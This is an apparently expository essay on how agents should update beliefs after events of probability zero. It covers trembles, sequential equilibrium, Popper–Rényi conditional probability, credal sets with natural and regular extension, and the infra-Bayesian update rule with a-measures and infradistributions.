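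We have good reasons to include the agent in the model. If we use a separate kernel, we assume a clean boundary between the agent and its environment, and Soares and Fallenstein doubt that we can always draw one. An action results from activity in many transistors, and some actions may take more computation than others and overheat the machine. We can miss this if we model the action as a single input set from outside.

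*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies a version of AIXI without the boundary between agent and environment. AIXI is an idealised agent that considers all computable environments and gives more weight to simpler ones. The modified agent, joint AIXI, uses a universal distribution over actions and observations together. This distribution gives every finite history positive probability, so Bayes' rule always works on them. However, the agent's actions are not samples from its beliefs, and it is hard to prove anything useful about the action sequence. The analysis treats the actions as if an adversary had chosen them.

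*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues that the two kinds of expectation should never differ, because an agent whose expectations about what would happen under an action differ from its expectations conditional on that action can be made to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. This objection is serious for the robot that values going right at 9.992 when the conditional expectation is 2.7. It does not directly apply to an action of probability zero, because there is then no conditional expectation to match.

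A kernel gives an untaken action a well-defined value, but that value may be wrong. *Musings on Exploration* cites work by Leike and Hutter on priors that give high probability to an environment in which any departure from a particular sequence of actions leads to hell. The agent never departs from the sequence, so it never learns whether doing so would lead to hell. One proposed remedy is for the agent to defer to a human when it suspects a trap.

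A kernel does not cover one kind of null history, in which an observation occurs that every hypothesis rules out. Each hypothesis's kernel still gives a prediction for what comes next, but the weights of the hypotheses become 0/0, so the agent can't combine the predictions.

### Trembles

We can restore the weights by giving the impossible observation a small probability under each hypothesis, then letting these probabilities tend to zero. Game theorists call these small probabilities *trembles*.

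Suppose hypotheses A and B are equally likely and both gave probability 0 to what has just happened. From here, A predicts seeds with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. If A's tremble is ε and B's is δ, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | observation) = ε / (ε + δ).

| Tremble of A | Tremble of B | Limit of P(A) | Forecast of seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | ε | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| ε | 3ε | 1/4 | 0.3 |
| ε | ε² | 1 | 0.9 |
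| ε² | ε | 0 | 0.1 |

All the trembles vanish in the limit, and the original hypotheses are the same in every row. Equal trembles return the prior weights. Trembles of different orders override any prior that gives both hypotheses positive weight. For example, if A starts with a weight of only 0.001 and the trembles are ε and ε², its posterior is 1/(1 + 999ε), which still tends to 1. (ε has to be much smaller than 0.001 before the posterior gets close to 1.)

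Equal trembles give a sensible answer in the heaven and hell example. The original environment, with prior weight 0.4, sends an agent that goes left to heaven forever, and its mirror image, with weight 0.6, sends it to hell. Suppose that each environment deviates from its rule with probability ε at every step, independently. If the agent goes left and finds heaven and then hell, the history requires one deviation under either environment, so the weights return to 0.4 and 0.6. If the agent then finds hell again, the history requires two deviations under the original environment but only one under the mirror image, so the weight of the mirror image tends to 1 as ε tends to 0. In this limit, only the hypotheses that require the fewest deviations keep any weight.

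The agent's own choices can tremble too. If it takes b with probability ε, independently of everything else, then

P(o | b) = ε × μ(o | b) / ε = μ(o | b).

The tremble's probability cancels, so we recover the kernel's answer for every ε. This depends on the tremble being independent of the hidden state of the world. If the probability of a tremble varies with that state, as it does with the robot's cosmic rays, conditioning on b also changes the probability of the state.

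Reinhard Selten introduced trembles to game theory in 1975, and David Kreps and Robert Wilson used them in 1982 to define *sequential equilibrium*. In a game with several moves, a player may have to respond to a move that has probability zero in equilibrium. To give the player a belief at that point, Kreps and Wilson take a sequence of strategies that give every move positive probability and converge to the equilibrium strategies. Bayes' rule gives a belief for each member of the sequence, and the player's belief in equilibrium is the limit of these beliefs.

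*Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (Watson, 2025) gives an example of what can happen without such a condition. A state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Player 1, who does not know the state, chooses an experiment that will reveal something about it. Player 2 sees the chosen experiment and its result, then decides whether to act. Player 2's payoff is 1 for acting in state 1, −2 for acting in state 0, and 0 for not acting. Player 1 always wants player 2 to act.

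Player 1's best experiment always reports 1 in state 1, and reports 1 half the time in state 0. After a report of 1, the probability of state 1 is (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3, which is just enough for player 2 to be willing to act. Player 2 therefore acts whenever the report is 1, which happens with probability 3/4. But under a weak definition of equilibrium, player 1 may instead choose an experiment that fully reveals the state, and player 2 then acts only half the time. Player 1 doesn't switch to the better experiment because player 2 would respond by becoming certain of state 0, even after a report of 1. This belief doesn't violate Bayes' rule, because the switch has probability zero.

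The belief makes little sense, because player 1 does not know the state, so switching cannot reveal anything about it. Trembles rule the belief out in a version of the game with finitely many experiments. If player 1 switches with probability ε in both states, ε cancels and player 2's belief after a report of 1 is 2/3. To make player 2 certain of state 0, the tremble would have to be much less likely in state 1 than in state 0.

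Watson turns this idea into a condition called *plain consistency*, which does not mention trembles. Roughly, suppose someone treats two things as independent and learns a fact about each. If the first fact had positive probability, they should update their beliefs about the first thing by Bayes' rule, even if the second fact had probability zero. They should also continue to treat the two things as independent.

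We can apply this condition to an agent whose beliefs treat its policy and environment as independent. A history occurs exactly when the policy would take the history's actions and the environment would return its observations. If the actions had probability zero but the observations did not, plain consistency requires the agent to update on the observations as usual, which is the rule for updating weights with a kernel. If the observations also had probability zero, the condition does not determine the weights, and we still have to choose the trembles.

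Trembles are also a problem in games with infinitely many possible actions. Such games are common in applications, but according to Watson, sequential equilibrium is not defined for them. With a continuum of actions, no strategy can give every action positive probability. Watson also notes that even in finite games, suitable sequences of strategies are often cumbersome to construct.

With finitely many actions, trembles can give every finite history of an agent positive probability, but they can also change the probabilities of events about the whole future. Suppose the agent's policy is always to take action a, but it trembles with probability ε at every step. For any ε above 0, it takes b infinitely often with probability 1, while without trembles it never takes b. So as ε goes to 0, the measures with trembles approach the original one on every cylinder event, but not on events about the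 whole future, such as taking b infinitely often. We can avoid this by making trembles less likely over time. If the probability of a tremble at step n is ε/2ⁿ, the probability that the agent never trembles is at least 1 − ε. Even with trembles, a single infinite history can have probability zero, as each infinite sequence of fair coin flips does.

### Conditional probability as the basic notion

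Instead of deriving conditional probabilities from P, we can take them as given. Weisberg, in *Varieties of Bayesianism*, states a minimal set of axioms based on work by Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi. There is a number p(B | A) for every event B and every nonempty event A, and

1. p(· | A) is a probability function for each A,
2. p(A | A) = 1, and
3. p(B and C | A) = p(B | A and C) × p(C | A).

The unconditional probability of A is p(A | Ω), where Ω is the whole space. Bayes' rule is now a theorem. Setting A = Ω in the third axiom gives p(B and C) = p(B | C) × p(C), and we can divide by p(C) if it is positive. If p(C) is zero, p(B | C) still has a value, but the equation does not determine it.

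The third axiom does connect null events to each other. For the bird that always presses lever 1, the probability of seeds given lever 3 can be any number. But once we choose a full distribution for what happens after the bird presses lever 3, further updating has to follow Bayes' rule until something occurs that also has probability zero under that distribution.

We can build such a function from a list of probability measures P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. To condition on an event, we use Bayes' rule with the first measure on the list that gives the event positive probability. The third axiom holds because if C has positive probability given A, the same measure applies to A and to "A and C", and if C has probability 0 given A, both sides are 0. Beliefs of this form are called *lexicographic*. In 1991, Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel developed a theory of choice for them in which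 later measures break ties between options that the earlier ones rank equally.

For the bird, P₁ could be the measure for always pressing lever 1, and P₂ the measure for always pressing lever 3 in the same environment. The probability of seeds given lever 3 is then 0.3. We get 0.3 because we used the environment to construct P₂. A list with a different P₂ could give 0.99 and still satisfy the axioms.

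Another way is to let probabilities be *infinitesimal*, so that the denominator is never zero. Abraham Robinson showed in the 1960s that infinitesimals can be added to the real numbers consistently. If hypotheses A and B start with equal weight and give the observation infinitesimal probabilities ε and ε², the posterior of A is 1/(1 + ε), which is infinitesimally less than 1. This is the same calculation as with trembles, except that no limit is taken. Rounding such conditional probabilities to the nearest real number gives ones that satisfy Popper and Rényi's axioms. Weisberg cites Vann McGee's result that the two approaches are to some extent equivalent, and reports that most Bayesians who want to solve the problem prefer the axioms.

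All of these approaches have drawbacks when the space is infinite. Infinitesimals, for example, do not fit well with countable additivity. If countably many outcomes each have infinitesimal probability ε, the partial sums ε, 2ε, 3ε, … have no least upper bound, because if s were an upper bound, s − ε would be a smaller one. The usual definition of an infinite sum therefore gives no total.

Weisberg's axioms require only finite additivity, but we can keep countable additivity and still condition on every nonempty event. We use the axiom of choice to order all infinite sequences of coin tosses so that every nonempty set of sequences has a first member. The list of measures then begins with the fair-coin measure, followed by the point masses on the sequences in that order. Conditional on any null event, the first sequence in it has probability 1. Every conditional distribution is countably additive,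 and all three axioms hold.

The resulting beliefs can be absurd. Suppose we put all sequences whose second toss is heads before all the others. Learning the results of all the odd-numbered tosses means conditioning on a null event that always contains sequences whose second toss is heads. So whatever those results are, the conditional probability that the second toss is heads is 1, although the unconditional probability is 1/2. This violates Kolmogorov's averaging requirement, which the axioms do not include.

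Rényi's own version avoids some of these problems by requiring countable additivity and permitting fewer events as conditions. For instance, it allows a uniform distribution over the entire real line, defined by dividing lengths, if the condition has positive, finite length. But that excludes null conditions such as a single point, which were the reason for wanting the axioms here.

### Conditioning on a partition or on an event

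We cannot add the averaging requirement to the axioms if p(B | A) is to depend only on B and A, because no such p satisfies it on the sphere. A great circle is a meridian whenever we choose two opposite points on it as the poles. For a given pair of poles, averaging requires almost every meridian to have the cosine density, which is zero at those poles and nowhere else. If each circle had a single distribution that worked for all choices of poles, then by Fubini's theorem almost every circle would need a density that matched the cosine density for almost every pair of poles on it. This is impossible because different pairs of poles give cosine densities with different zeros.

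Easwaran keeps the averaging requirement and accepts that conditional probability depends on B, A, and the partition of possibilities that A belongs to. The main argument for this is that people use conditional probabilities to plan how to respond to evidence, and in that use the partition is the list of things they might learn. If they would assign probability 1 to heads on the second toss after every possible result of an experiment, it is hard to see why they should wait for the result before believing that the second toss lands heads.

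Berti and colleagues want to condition on events. The Fubini argument assumes that the distributions vary measurably from circle to circle. Their strategies need not be measurable, but they must always give the conditioning event probability one. A strategy depends on the sigma-algebra only through its atoms, so two sigma-algebras with the same atoms have the same strategies. This fits the idea that one learns which atom occurred.

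Strategies exist in most cases of interest. On a standard Borel space, a strategy exists if the set of pairs of outcomes lying in the same atom is Borel. This condition holds for the tail of an infinite history. For more general partitions, existence can depend on the axioms of set theory. Berti and colleagues cite a theorem by Lester Dubins and Karel Prikry that the usual axioms can neither prove nor refute the claim that the uniform distribution on [0, 1] has a strategy for every partition into Borel sets.

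The drawback of strategies is how much freedom they leave. Berti and colleagues prove, under mild conditions on the spaces, that for any prior and any function Y of the data that takes each value with probability zero, there is a posterior that depends on the data only through Y. They see this as consistent with a subjective view of probability, in which people first decide which samples carry the same information and then choose a posterior for each group. But suppose the data are a noisy reading of a parameter and a second reading from an unrelated instrument, and let Y be the second reading. The theorem then allows a posterior that depends only on the irrelevant reading. A regular conditional probability could do this only on a null set of readings. Letting the answer depend on the partition seems better than permitting this.

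The two accounts don't differ for actions the agent never takes, because both require the conditional distributions to average back to P, which leaves any distribution with weight zero in that average unconstrained.

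## Updating a set of probability distributions

Every repair so far has started from a single measure P, but an agent whose prior leaves out the true environment may forecast wrongly forever. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Alexander Appel (writing as Diffractor) and Vanessa Kosoy argue that a real-world agent's prior always leaves out the true environment. The world contains the agent, and perhaps other agents more complex than it, so no hypothesis the agent can compute describes the world exactly. They therefore look for guarantees that assume only that the environment has some simple property the agent can exploit.

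One example is the property that every other bit of an endless sequence is 0. The set of all distributions that make every other bit 0 with certainty expresses this property and nothing more, whereas any single distribution would also assign probabilities to the remaining bits. This set is closed and convex, so it is a credal set.

### Judging a policy by its worst member

For an agent that acts, a hypothesis is a set of environments. Each policy π turns it into a set C(π) of distributions over infinite histories, one for each environment. Without probabilities for the members, the agent can't average over them. The *maximin rule* ranks policies by

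V(π) = min E_P[U], with the minimum over all P in C(π),

where U is the utility of an infinite history, and picks the policy with the highest V. If the true environment is in the set, the agent's expected utility is at least V(π). Adding mixtures of members doesn't change V, since the expected utility under a mixture lies between those under its components. We can therefore assume that the set is convex.

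The rule scores a policy by its worst expected value across the set, not by its worst outcome, so a small chance of disaster counts only in proportion to its probability. An infra-Bayesian agent can also assign ordinary probabilities to several sets of distributions. Suppose a bird gives probability 0.95 to the hypothesis that its levers work normally, and 0.05 to a hypothesis so broad that, under its worst distribution, everything is destroyed whatever the bird does. The second hypothesis adds 0.05 × 0 to the value of every policy, so the bird ranks its policies exactly as if the levers were sure to work normally.

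### Updating every member

The obvious way to update a set on an event B is to apply Bayes' rule to each member:

C | B = {P(· | B) : P in C and P(B) > 0}.

This is ordinary conditioning when the set has only one member. With more members, it can violate *dynamic consistency*, the property that the plan the agent judged best in advance is still best after the observation.

The introduction to infra-Bayesianism shows this with two environments. In both, the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". In COPY, the agent gets 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands tails, the agent gets 0.5 whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent assigns no probabilities to the two environments.

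| Plan | Expected value in COPY | Expected value in REVERSE HEADS | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Name the other side | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to always say "tails". Suppose the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this outcome probability 1/2, so Bayes' rule removes neither. Now "heads" pays 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while "tails" pays 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Each answer has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent no longer has any reason to say "tails".

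The preference disappears because the two answers have different worst environments, which yield different amounts when the coin lands tails. Assuming the agent would say "tails" in that case, the tails branch contributes 0.5 to the expected value in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If the agent says "tails" after heads, its worst environment is COPY, where the expected value is 0 + 0.5. If it says "heads" after heads, its worst environment is REVERSE HEADS, where the expected value is 0 + 0.25. Updating on heads removes the tails term from both sums, so both answers have a worst-case value of 0.

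Judged before the coin toss, the agent could do better by randomising. Suppose it says "tails" after tails, and after heads it says "tails" with probability p. Its expected value is 1 − p/2 in COPY and 0.25 + p/2 in REVERSE HEADS. The lower of these is highest at p = 3/4, where both are 0.625. After the coin lands heads, the values are 1 − p and p, so the best choice is p = 1/2. In this version, the worst environment for a given plan can also change after heads. With p = 0.6, it is REVERSE HEADS before the toss (0.55 against 0.70) but COPY after heads (0.4 against 0.6).

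Diffractor and Vanessa restrict their agents to deterministic policies, partly because a random number generator belongs to the environment and may be biased or insecure. Randomising also doesn't remove the inconsistency. The infra-Bayesian update rule does, by keeping the contribution of the other branch. The rule has a precursor in work by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler.

### Observations that make the agent worse off

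In the coin game, updating only produced a tie. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) shows that it can also make an agent abandon a good plan after every possible observation. In the paper's example, an agent has to guess whether Y is 0 or 1, knowing that Y = 1 has probability 2/3. Before guessing, it sees another quantity X, but it knows nothing about how X and Y are related. The credal set therefore contains every joint distribution of X and Y in which Y = 1 has probability 2/3.

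Before seeing X, the agent's best plan is to ignore it and guess that Y = 1, which is right with probability 2/3 under every distribution in the set. After seeing X = 0, the updated set contains every distribution for Y. One member of the original set makes Y equal to X, so it now gives Y = 1 probability 0. Another makes Y equal to 1 whenever X is 0, so it now gives Y = 1 probability 1. The best worst-case choice is then to guess at random, which is right half the time. The same happens after X = 1. The agent can foresee this, so before seeing X it would judge it better not to look.

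This widening of the set is called *dilation*, and it is sometimes reasonable. In an example due to Peter Walley, a fair coin is tossed twice, but the second result may depend on the first in any way. Before the first toss, the second has probability 1/2 of landing heads. Once the agent knows the first result, that probability can be anything from 0 to 1, because the two results may always be equal or always opposite. The agent never knew how the second result depended on the first, but this ignorance didn't affect its forecast of the second toss until it saw the first.

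de Cooman and Zaffalon, in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, give a medical example. A patient is healthy with probability 0.99, and a test always reveals the truth, but the result has gone missing. If nobody knows why results go missing, the probability that the patient is healthy could now be anything from 0 to 1. Perhaps only negative results get lost, or only positive ones. Sticking to 0.99 would assume that the loss has nothing to do with the result. They regard the indeterminacy as a consequence of what one doesn't know about the loss, and say that the remedy is to find out more.

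Conditioning every member also ignores how well each of them predicted the observation. Suppose a set has two members, A and B, with numbers that fit one of Grünwald and Halpern's examples. A gives X = 0 probability 0.9, and B gives it probability 0.1. If X = 0, then Y is 1 with probability 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B. If X = 1, then Y is 1 with probability 0.1 under A and 0.9 under B. Always guessing that Y is 1 is right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 under either member. After the agent observes X = 0, the updated set treats A and B alike, even though A gave that observation nine times the probability that B did. The agent then tosses a coin and is right half the time.

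### Choosing the distribution before or after the observation

Grünwald and Halpern explain the inconsistency with two games against a bookie who wants the agent to lose. In the first, the bookie picks a distribution from the set before anyone sees X, and the best plan made in advance is the agent's equilibrium strategy. In the second, the bookie picks after seeing X, and conditioning every distribution in the set gives the right strategy. On their account, an agent that plans in advance and then conditions every distribution has switched from the first game to the second.

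The inconsistency disappears if the set already contains every distribution the bookie could produce by waiting. Such a set is called *rectangular*. If we take the probabilities of the observations from one member and the conditional distribution after each observation from any member, possibly a different one each time, the result is always in the set. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider introduced the general form of this condition in 2003. Grünwald and Halpern prove that if the set is rectangular, every rule that is optimal after each observation is also optimal in advance.

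Making a set rectangular can discard information the agent had. For COPY and REVERSE HEADS, we would have to add an environment that gives the same rewards as COPY after heads and as REVERSE HEADS after tails, and another with the opposite combination. The guarantee for always saying "tails" then falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the same as for naming the side that came up. The agent is now consistent because it is indifferent both before and after the toss. In the example with X and Y, the smallest rectangular set that contains the original contains every joint distribution, including those in which Y is never 1, so the agent loses its only piece of information, that Y = 1 has probability 2/3.

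### When some members exclude the observation

Rectangularity is not quite enough if some members of the set give an observation probability zero. In another of Grünwald and Halpern's examples, the agent has to guess which of three values Y will take. After X = 0, all three are equally likely under both members of the set. The first member gives X = 1 probability 1/2 and, after X = 1, gives the three values probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The second member gives X = 1 probability zero.

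Under the second member, the agent is right with probability 1/3 whatever it plans to do after X = 1. A plan to guess the second value after X = 1 is right with probability about 0.37 under the first member, so its worst case is also 1/3. The maximin rule therefore ranks guessing the first value and guessing the second equally in advance. Once X = 1 occurs, only the first member remains, and guessing the first value is clearly better.

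To state the choices for such events, let the *lower probability* of B be the smallest probability that any member gives it, and the *upper probability* the largest. If the lower probability is positive, we can update every member by Bayes' rule without difficulty. De Cooman and Zaffalon describe the result with the *generalised Bayes rule*, which defines the updated worst-case value of a quantity f as the number x that solves

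min E_P[(f − x), counted only where B occurs] = 0, with the minimum over P in C.

The lower expectation of f given B is the price x at which buying f, in a deal that is called off unless B occurs, has a lowest expected value of 0 over the set of distributions. There is only one such price if the lower probability of B is positive, but there may be many if it is zero.

Suppose a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, and the agent has no idea which. Its credal set contains one member for each w from 0 to 1, where w is the probability that the coin always lands heads. "Heads on the first toss" therefore has lower probability 0 and upper probability 1. Let f be 1 if the second toss is heads and 0 if it is tails. The expected value in the equation is then w(1 − x). For any x between 0 and 1, the minimum of this value over w is 0, at w = 0, so every such x is a solution. For the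 member with w = 0, the equation reduces to x × 0 = 0, as in ordinary conditioning on null events.

Walley defined two ways of choosing a solution:

- *Natural extension* takes the most cautious one. If the lower probability of B is zero, it values f at its smallest value anywhere in B. This is the *vacuous* answer, since it uses nothing except the fact that B occurred.
- *Regular extension* discards the members that gave B probability zero, updates the others by Bayes' rule, and takes the worst. Only if every member excluded B does it give the vacuous answer.

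After heads on the first toss, natural extension lets the probability of heads on the second be anything from 0 to 1, although every member of the original set assigned probability 1 to the two tosses agreeing. Regular extension drops the member with w = 0, and all the remaining members give heads on the second toss probability 1, which is surely the right answer.

For agents with infinite histories, lower probability zero is the normal case. Suppose the credal set represents the hypothesis "every other bit is 0", and the first bit, which the hypothesis leaves open, is 1. Some members assigned this probability zero, so the observation has lower probability zero. Natural extension then allows every continuation, including those with a 1 where the hypothesis requires a 0, so the agent loses its whole hypothesis after one bit that was compatible with it. Under regular extension, every remaining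 member still assigns probability 1 to every other bit being 0, however long the record grows. The formula for C | B uses regular extension, as do Grünwald and Halpern.

According to *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017), it seems reasonable to conclude that a measure is at least partly incorrect if it gave probability zero to something we have just observed. This is the argument for dropping such members from the set. But regular extension keeps any member that gave the observation positive probability, however small. Suppose member A predicts seeds with probability 0.9 after the observation and member B with probability 0.1, and B gave the observation probability δ. The lowest updated probability of seeds is 0.1 for every positive δ, even one in a billion, but it jumps to 0.9 at δ = 0 because B is dropped. So the earlier complaint that updating ignores how well each member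 predicted the observation still applies, except to members that gave it probability zero.

### Learning from almost no prior information

Regular extension lets some agents learn when they otherwise could not. *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014) describes a model by Walley for estimating an unknown chance. The model uses a set of priors, one for each initial estimate t between 0 and 1, and each prior carries as much weight as a single observation. After one success in three trials, the estimates are (1 + t)/4, which range from 0.25 to 0.5, and this interval narrows with more data. But a success on the first trial has lower probability zero, because t can be as close to 0 as we like. De Cooman and Zaffalon note that natural extension would make all inferences in this model vacuous.

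Other sets are too broad for either extension to help. One example is the set of priors for the machine whose bias is 1/3 or 2/3, when the initial probability w of bias 1/3 can be anything from 0 to 1. Both biases give every finite record positive probability, so the two extensions agree. After ten more 0s than 1s, the odds in favour of 1/3 are multiplied by 1,024 under every prior. But the prior with w = 0 still has posterior 0, and the posteriors of the whole set still fill the interval from 0 to 1. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) describes a general limitation of the generalised Bayes rule, which is that it cannot update without prior information, however strong the data are. Restricting w to between 0.01 and 0.99 avoids the problem here, since the same record then gives posteriors from about 0.91 to almost 1.

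If every distribution in the set gives the observation probability zero, the vacuous answer may discard useful information. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* considers networks in which each variable has its own set of conditional distributions for every combination of values of its parents, the variables that directly influence it. If the whole network gives the observed parent values upper probability zero, the paper's preferred approach is to keep using the variable's own conditional distributions for those values. This is the same repair as keeping the environment as a kernel.

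*Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) replaces the credal set with the set of all gambles that the agent would accept. For the bird that always presses lever 1, any gamble that is called off unless it presses lever 3 has expected value zero, whatever the prizes. The set of accepted gambles records whether the agent would accept such a gamble, which the expected value doesn't determine. Suppose the gamble pays 1 if lever 3 releases seeds, and the agent would buy it at any price below 0.3 but none above. The agent's lower probability of seeds, conditional on the bird pressing lever 3, is then 0.3. The model doesn't force this conditional probability to be vacuous, but someone has to specify the 0.3, as with a list of measures.

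### Should the later self defer to the earlier one?

The case against updating every member assumes that dynamic consistency matters, which some readers of the introduction doubted. One asked why an agent that has seen heads should care what its past self preferred, or let payoffs in the tails branch decide its choice when that branch didn't happen. The reader changed one payoff in REVERSE HEADS so that saying "heads" pays 0.1 when the coin lands heads. In advance, "always tails" is still best. It guarantees 0.5, while naming the side that came up guarantees 0.3. After heads, however, "heads" guarantees 0.1 and "tails" guarantees nothing.

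Kosoy replied that one could ask the same about Bayes' rule, namely why today's beliefs should be tied to yesterday's if priors are subjective. She still thought it worth asking how an agent's successors would have to behave to be optimal by its current standards. They would use Bayes' rule if the agent has a single distribution, and a different rule if it has a set. She added that learning theorists judge an algorithm from the standpoint of the prior, by how far its results fall short of the best policy's, so an algorithm designed to meet such a standard should stay consistent with it. She allowed an exception when the earlier self has reason to trust the later self's reasoning more than its own, for instance because the later self has seen the results of long computations.

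Appel answered with questions about counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which paying after losing a coin toss is worthwhile only because of what one would have received after winning. Appel asked whether readers would pay if this happened repeatedly, and whether, if warned beforehand, they would buy a device that forced them to pay. Someone who would buy the device agrees that, judged before the toss, planning to pay was better. They could still deny that this gives them a reason to pay after losing if they have no device.

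Kosoy's comparison with Bayes' rule is inexact. With a single distribution, the plan that is best in advance is also best after every observation of positive probability, but with a set of distributions, an agent that keeps to the best advance plan has to accept a lower guarantee after an observation than it could get by switching plans.

Grünwald and Halpern's equilibrium makes this sacrifice look smaller, at least if the agent may randomise. They show that the best rule in advance is also optimal against the mixture of members that the bookie would choose. For the original payoffs of COPY and REVERSE HEADS, this is an equal mixture of the two. Given heads, both answers are then worth 1/2, so a later self that adopted this mixture as its belief would neither lose nor gain by saying "tails" with probability 3/4, as planned. The plan protects the guarantee across both branches, and only someone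 who still cares about that guarantee has a reason to say "tails" with probability 3/4 rather than 1/2.

Another reader raised an objection about bounded agents, whose limited computing power forces them to revise their whole way of modelling the world when they meet something new. The strongest arguments for dynamic consistency are *Dutch books*, sets of bets that an inconsistent agent accepts one after another and is certain to lose money on. According to this reader, these arguments require the agent to return to a situation much like its starting point, which doesn't happen in such a revision. Humans aren't dynamically consistent, and an AI that has to model changes in human values may need a theory that fits them. The reader suggested requiring only that an agent not lose too much utility through inconsistency, and proposed that consistency is worth the computation it takes only where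 somebody is likely to exploit its absence.

Kosoy saw no need to weaken dynamic consistency, since the formalism already satisfies it, and said that boundedly rational agents can be dynamically consistent, depending on how bounded they are. She still expected practical algorithms to use simpler updates. She suspected that in environments where the agent can always get from any state to any other, it could forget everything except the current state with little loss. Appel said that a relaxed form of dynamic consistency would be extremely interesting, but that they hadn't found one.

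## The infra-Bayesian update rule

Updating every member of a credal set by Bayes' rule discards the utility that each member assigns to the branches that did not happen. The infra-Bayesian rule keeps this utility as a number attached to each member.

This matters, for example, in a game where an agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then either plays safe or takes a risk. The agent's credal set has two members, A and B, which differ in what the risk pays.

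| Choice | Payoff under A | Payoff under B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, after either result | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Risk, after heads | 1 | 0.2 |
| Risk, after tails | 0.2 | 1 |

In advance, the best plan is to take the risk after either result, which is worth (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6 under both members. Always playing safe is worth 0.5, and taking the risk after only one of the results has a worst case of 0.35. But if the agent updates both members on heads, taking the risk guarantees only 0.2, while playing safe guarantees 0.5. The same happens after tails, so the agent always plays safe and is guaranteed 0.5 instead of 0.6.

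After heads, the agent can see why its plan was good only if it remembers that the risk after tails contributes 0.1 to its expected utility under A and 0.5 under B. Including these amounts, taking the risk after heads is worth 0.5 + 0.1 under A and 0.1 + 0.5 under B, so it guarantees 0.6. Playing safe is worth 0.25 + 0.1 under A and 0.25 + 0.5 under B, so it guarantees only 0.35.

### A-measures and infradistributions

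An *a-measure* (short for "affine measure") is a pair (m, b), where m is a measure on infinite histories whose total need not be 1, and b is a number of at least 0. It values a function f, which gives each infinite history a utility between 0 and 1, at

m(f) + b,

where m(f) is the integral of f with respect to m. The measure covers what can still happen, and b is the utility from branches that the observations have ruled out. A member P of a credal set starts as the pair (P, 0). After heads in the game, A's measure has total mass 1/2 and its b is 0.1, while B's has total mass 1/2 and its b is 0.5.

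Leaving the measures unnormalised preserves how much probability each member gave the observation, which is lost when every member is updated by Bayes' rule. But leaving them unnormalised without adding b would be worse than using Bayes' rule. In an example from Appel and Kosoy, one member gave the observation probability 0.5 and another gave it 0.01. Suppose the agent's average payoff after the observation is 0.4 under the first member and 0.9 under the second. Multiplied by those probabilities, the payoffs are 0.2 and 0.009, so the second member determines the worst case even though it gave the observation almost no probability. If the average payoff on the other branches is 0.6 under both members, b is 0.3 for the first and 0.594 for the second. The totals are then 0.5 and 0.603, so the first member, which gave the observation more probability, determines the worst case.

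An *infradistribution* is a set H of a-measures that values each f by its worst member:

E_H(f) = inf (m(f) + b), over all (m, b) in H.

The set has to be nonempty, closed and convex, and E_H(f) has to vary continuously with f, in a uniform sense. It also has to be normalised, which means that the constant 0 has value 0 and the constant 1 has value 1, as they do for a probability distribution. Finally, it has to contain every pair that one could add without lowering the value of any f. (Some of these extra pairs have measures with negative parts, offset by a large enough b. They are never needed to find the worst case, so we can ignore them here.)

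The last condition ensures that any two different infradistributions give some f different values, so we can work with the function h(f) = E_H(f) instead of the set. This function never decreases when f increases, it satisfies h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, and it is *concave*, meaning that a mixture of two payoffs is worth at least the same mixture of their values. Concavity holds because payoffs that do badly under different members of the set can hedge each other. Conversely, Appel and Kosoy prove that every continuous function h with these properties comes from exactly one infradistribution, the set of all permitted pairs with m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every f. An ordinary probability distribution is the special case where h is linear.

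### Deriving the rule

Let L be a cylinder event, such as "the history begins with heads", and write L also for the function that is 1 on the event and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the agent's plan yields utility g where L does not happen, and the agent is choosing between ways to continue after L. A continuation with utility f on L is worth

h(Lf + (1 − L)g)

when judged in advance, since the function in brackets equals f on L and g everywhere else. Dynamic consistency requires the agent to rank continuations in the same order after it observes L. The simplest way to achieve this is to keep using the same number as the value of f. This is the *raw update*.

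For a single a-measure, we can separate the part of the integral on L from the rest:

m(Lf + (1 − L)g) + b = (mL)(f) + [b + m((1 − L)g)],

where mL is the part of m that lies on L. So the raw update replaces each pair:

(m, b) → (mL, b + m((1 − L)g)).

The measure loses everything outside L, and b gains the utility that the lost part would have provided.

The raw update already determines every choice, but it does not give an infradistribution, because the constant 0 on L now has value h((1 − L)g), which may be positive, and the constant 1 may have a value below 1. To normalise, we subtract the value of the constant 0 from every b, then divide every m and b by the remaining value of the constant 1. In terms of h, the complete rule is

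h(f | L, g) = [h(Lf + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g)] / [h(L + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g)].

In the game, the constant 0 has value 0.1 after heads, the smaller of 0.1 and 0.5, and the constant 1 has value 0.6. We therefore subtract 0.1 from each b, then divide both the measures and the b terms by 0.5, the difference between the two values. A becomes an ordinary probability distribution with b = 0, and B becomes a measure with b = 0.8. Taking the risk now has value 1, since it is worth 1 under A and 0.2 + 0.8 under B. Playing safe has value 0.5, its value under A.

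Any increasing transformation of the raw values would preserve the ranking. Shifting and scaling also preserve the relative sizes of gains and losses, which the agent needs when it combines several infradistributions using ordinary probabilities.

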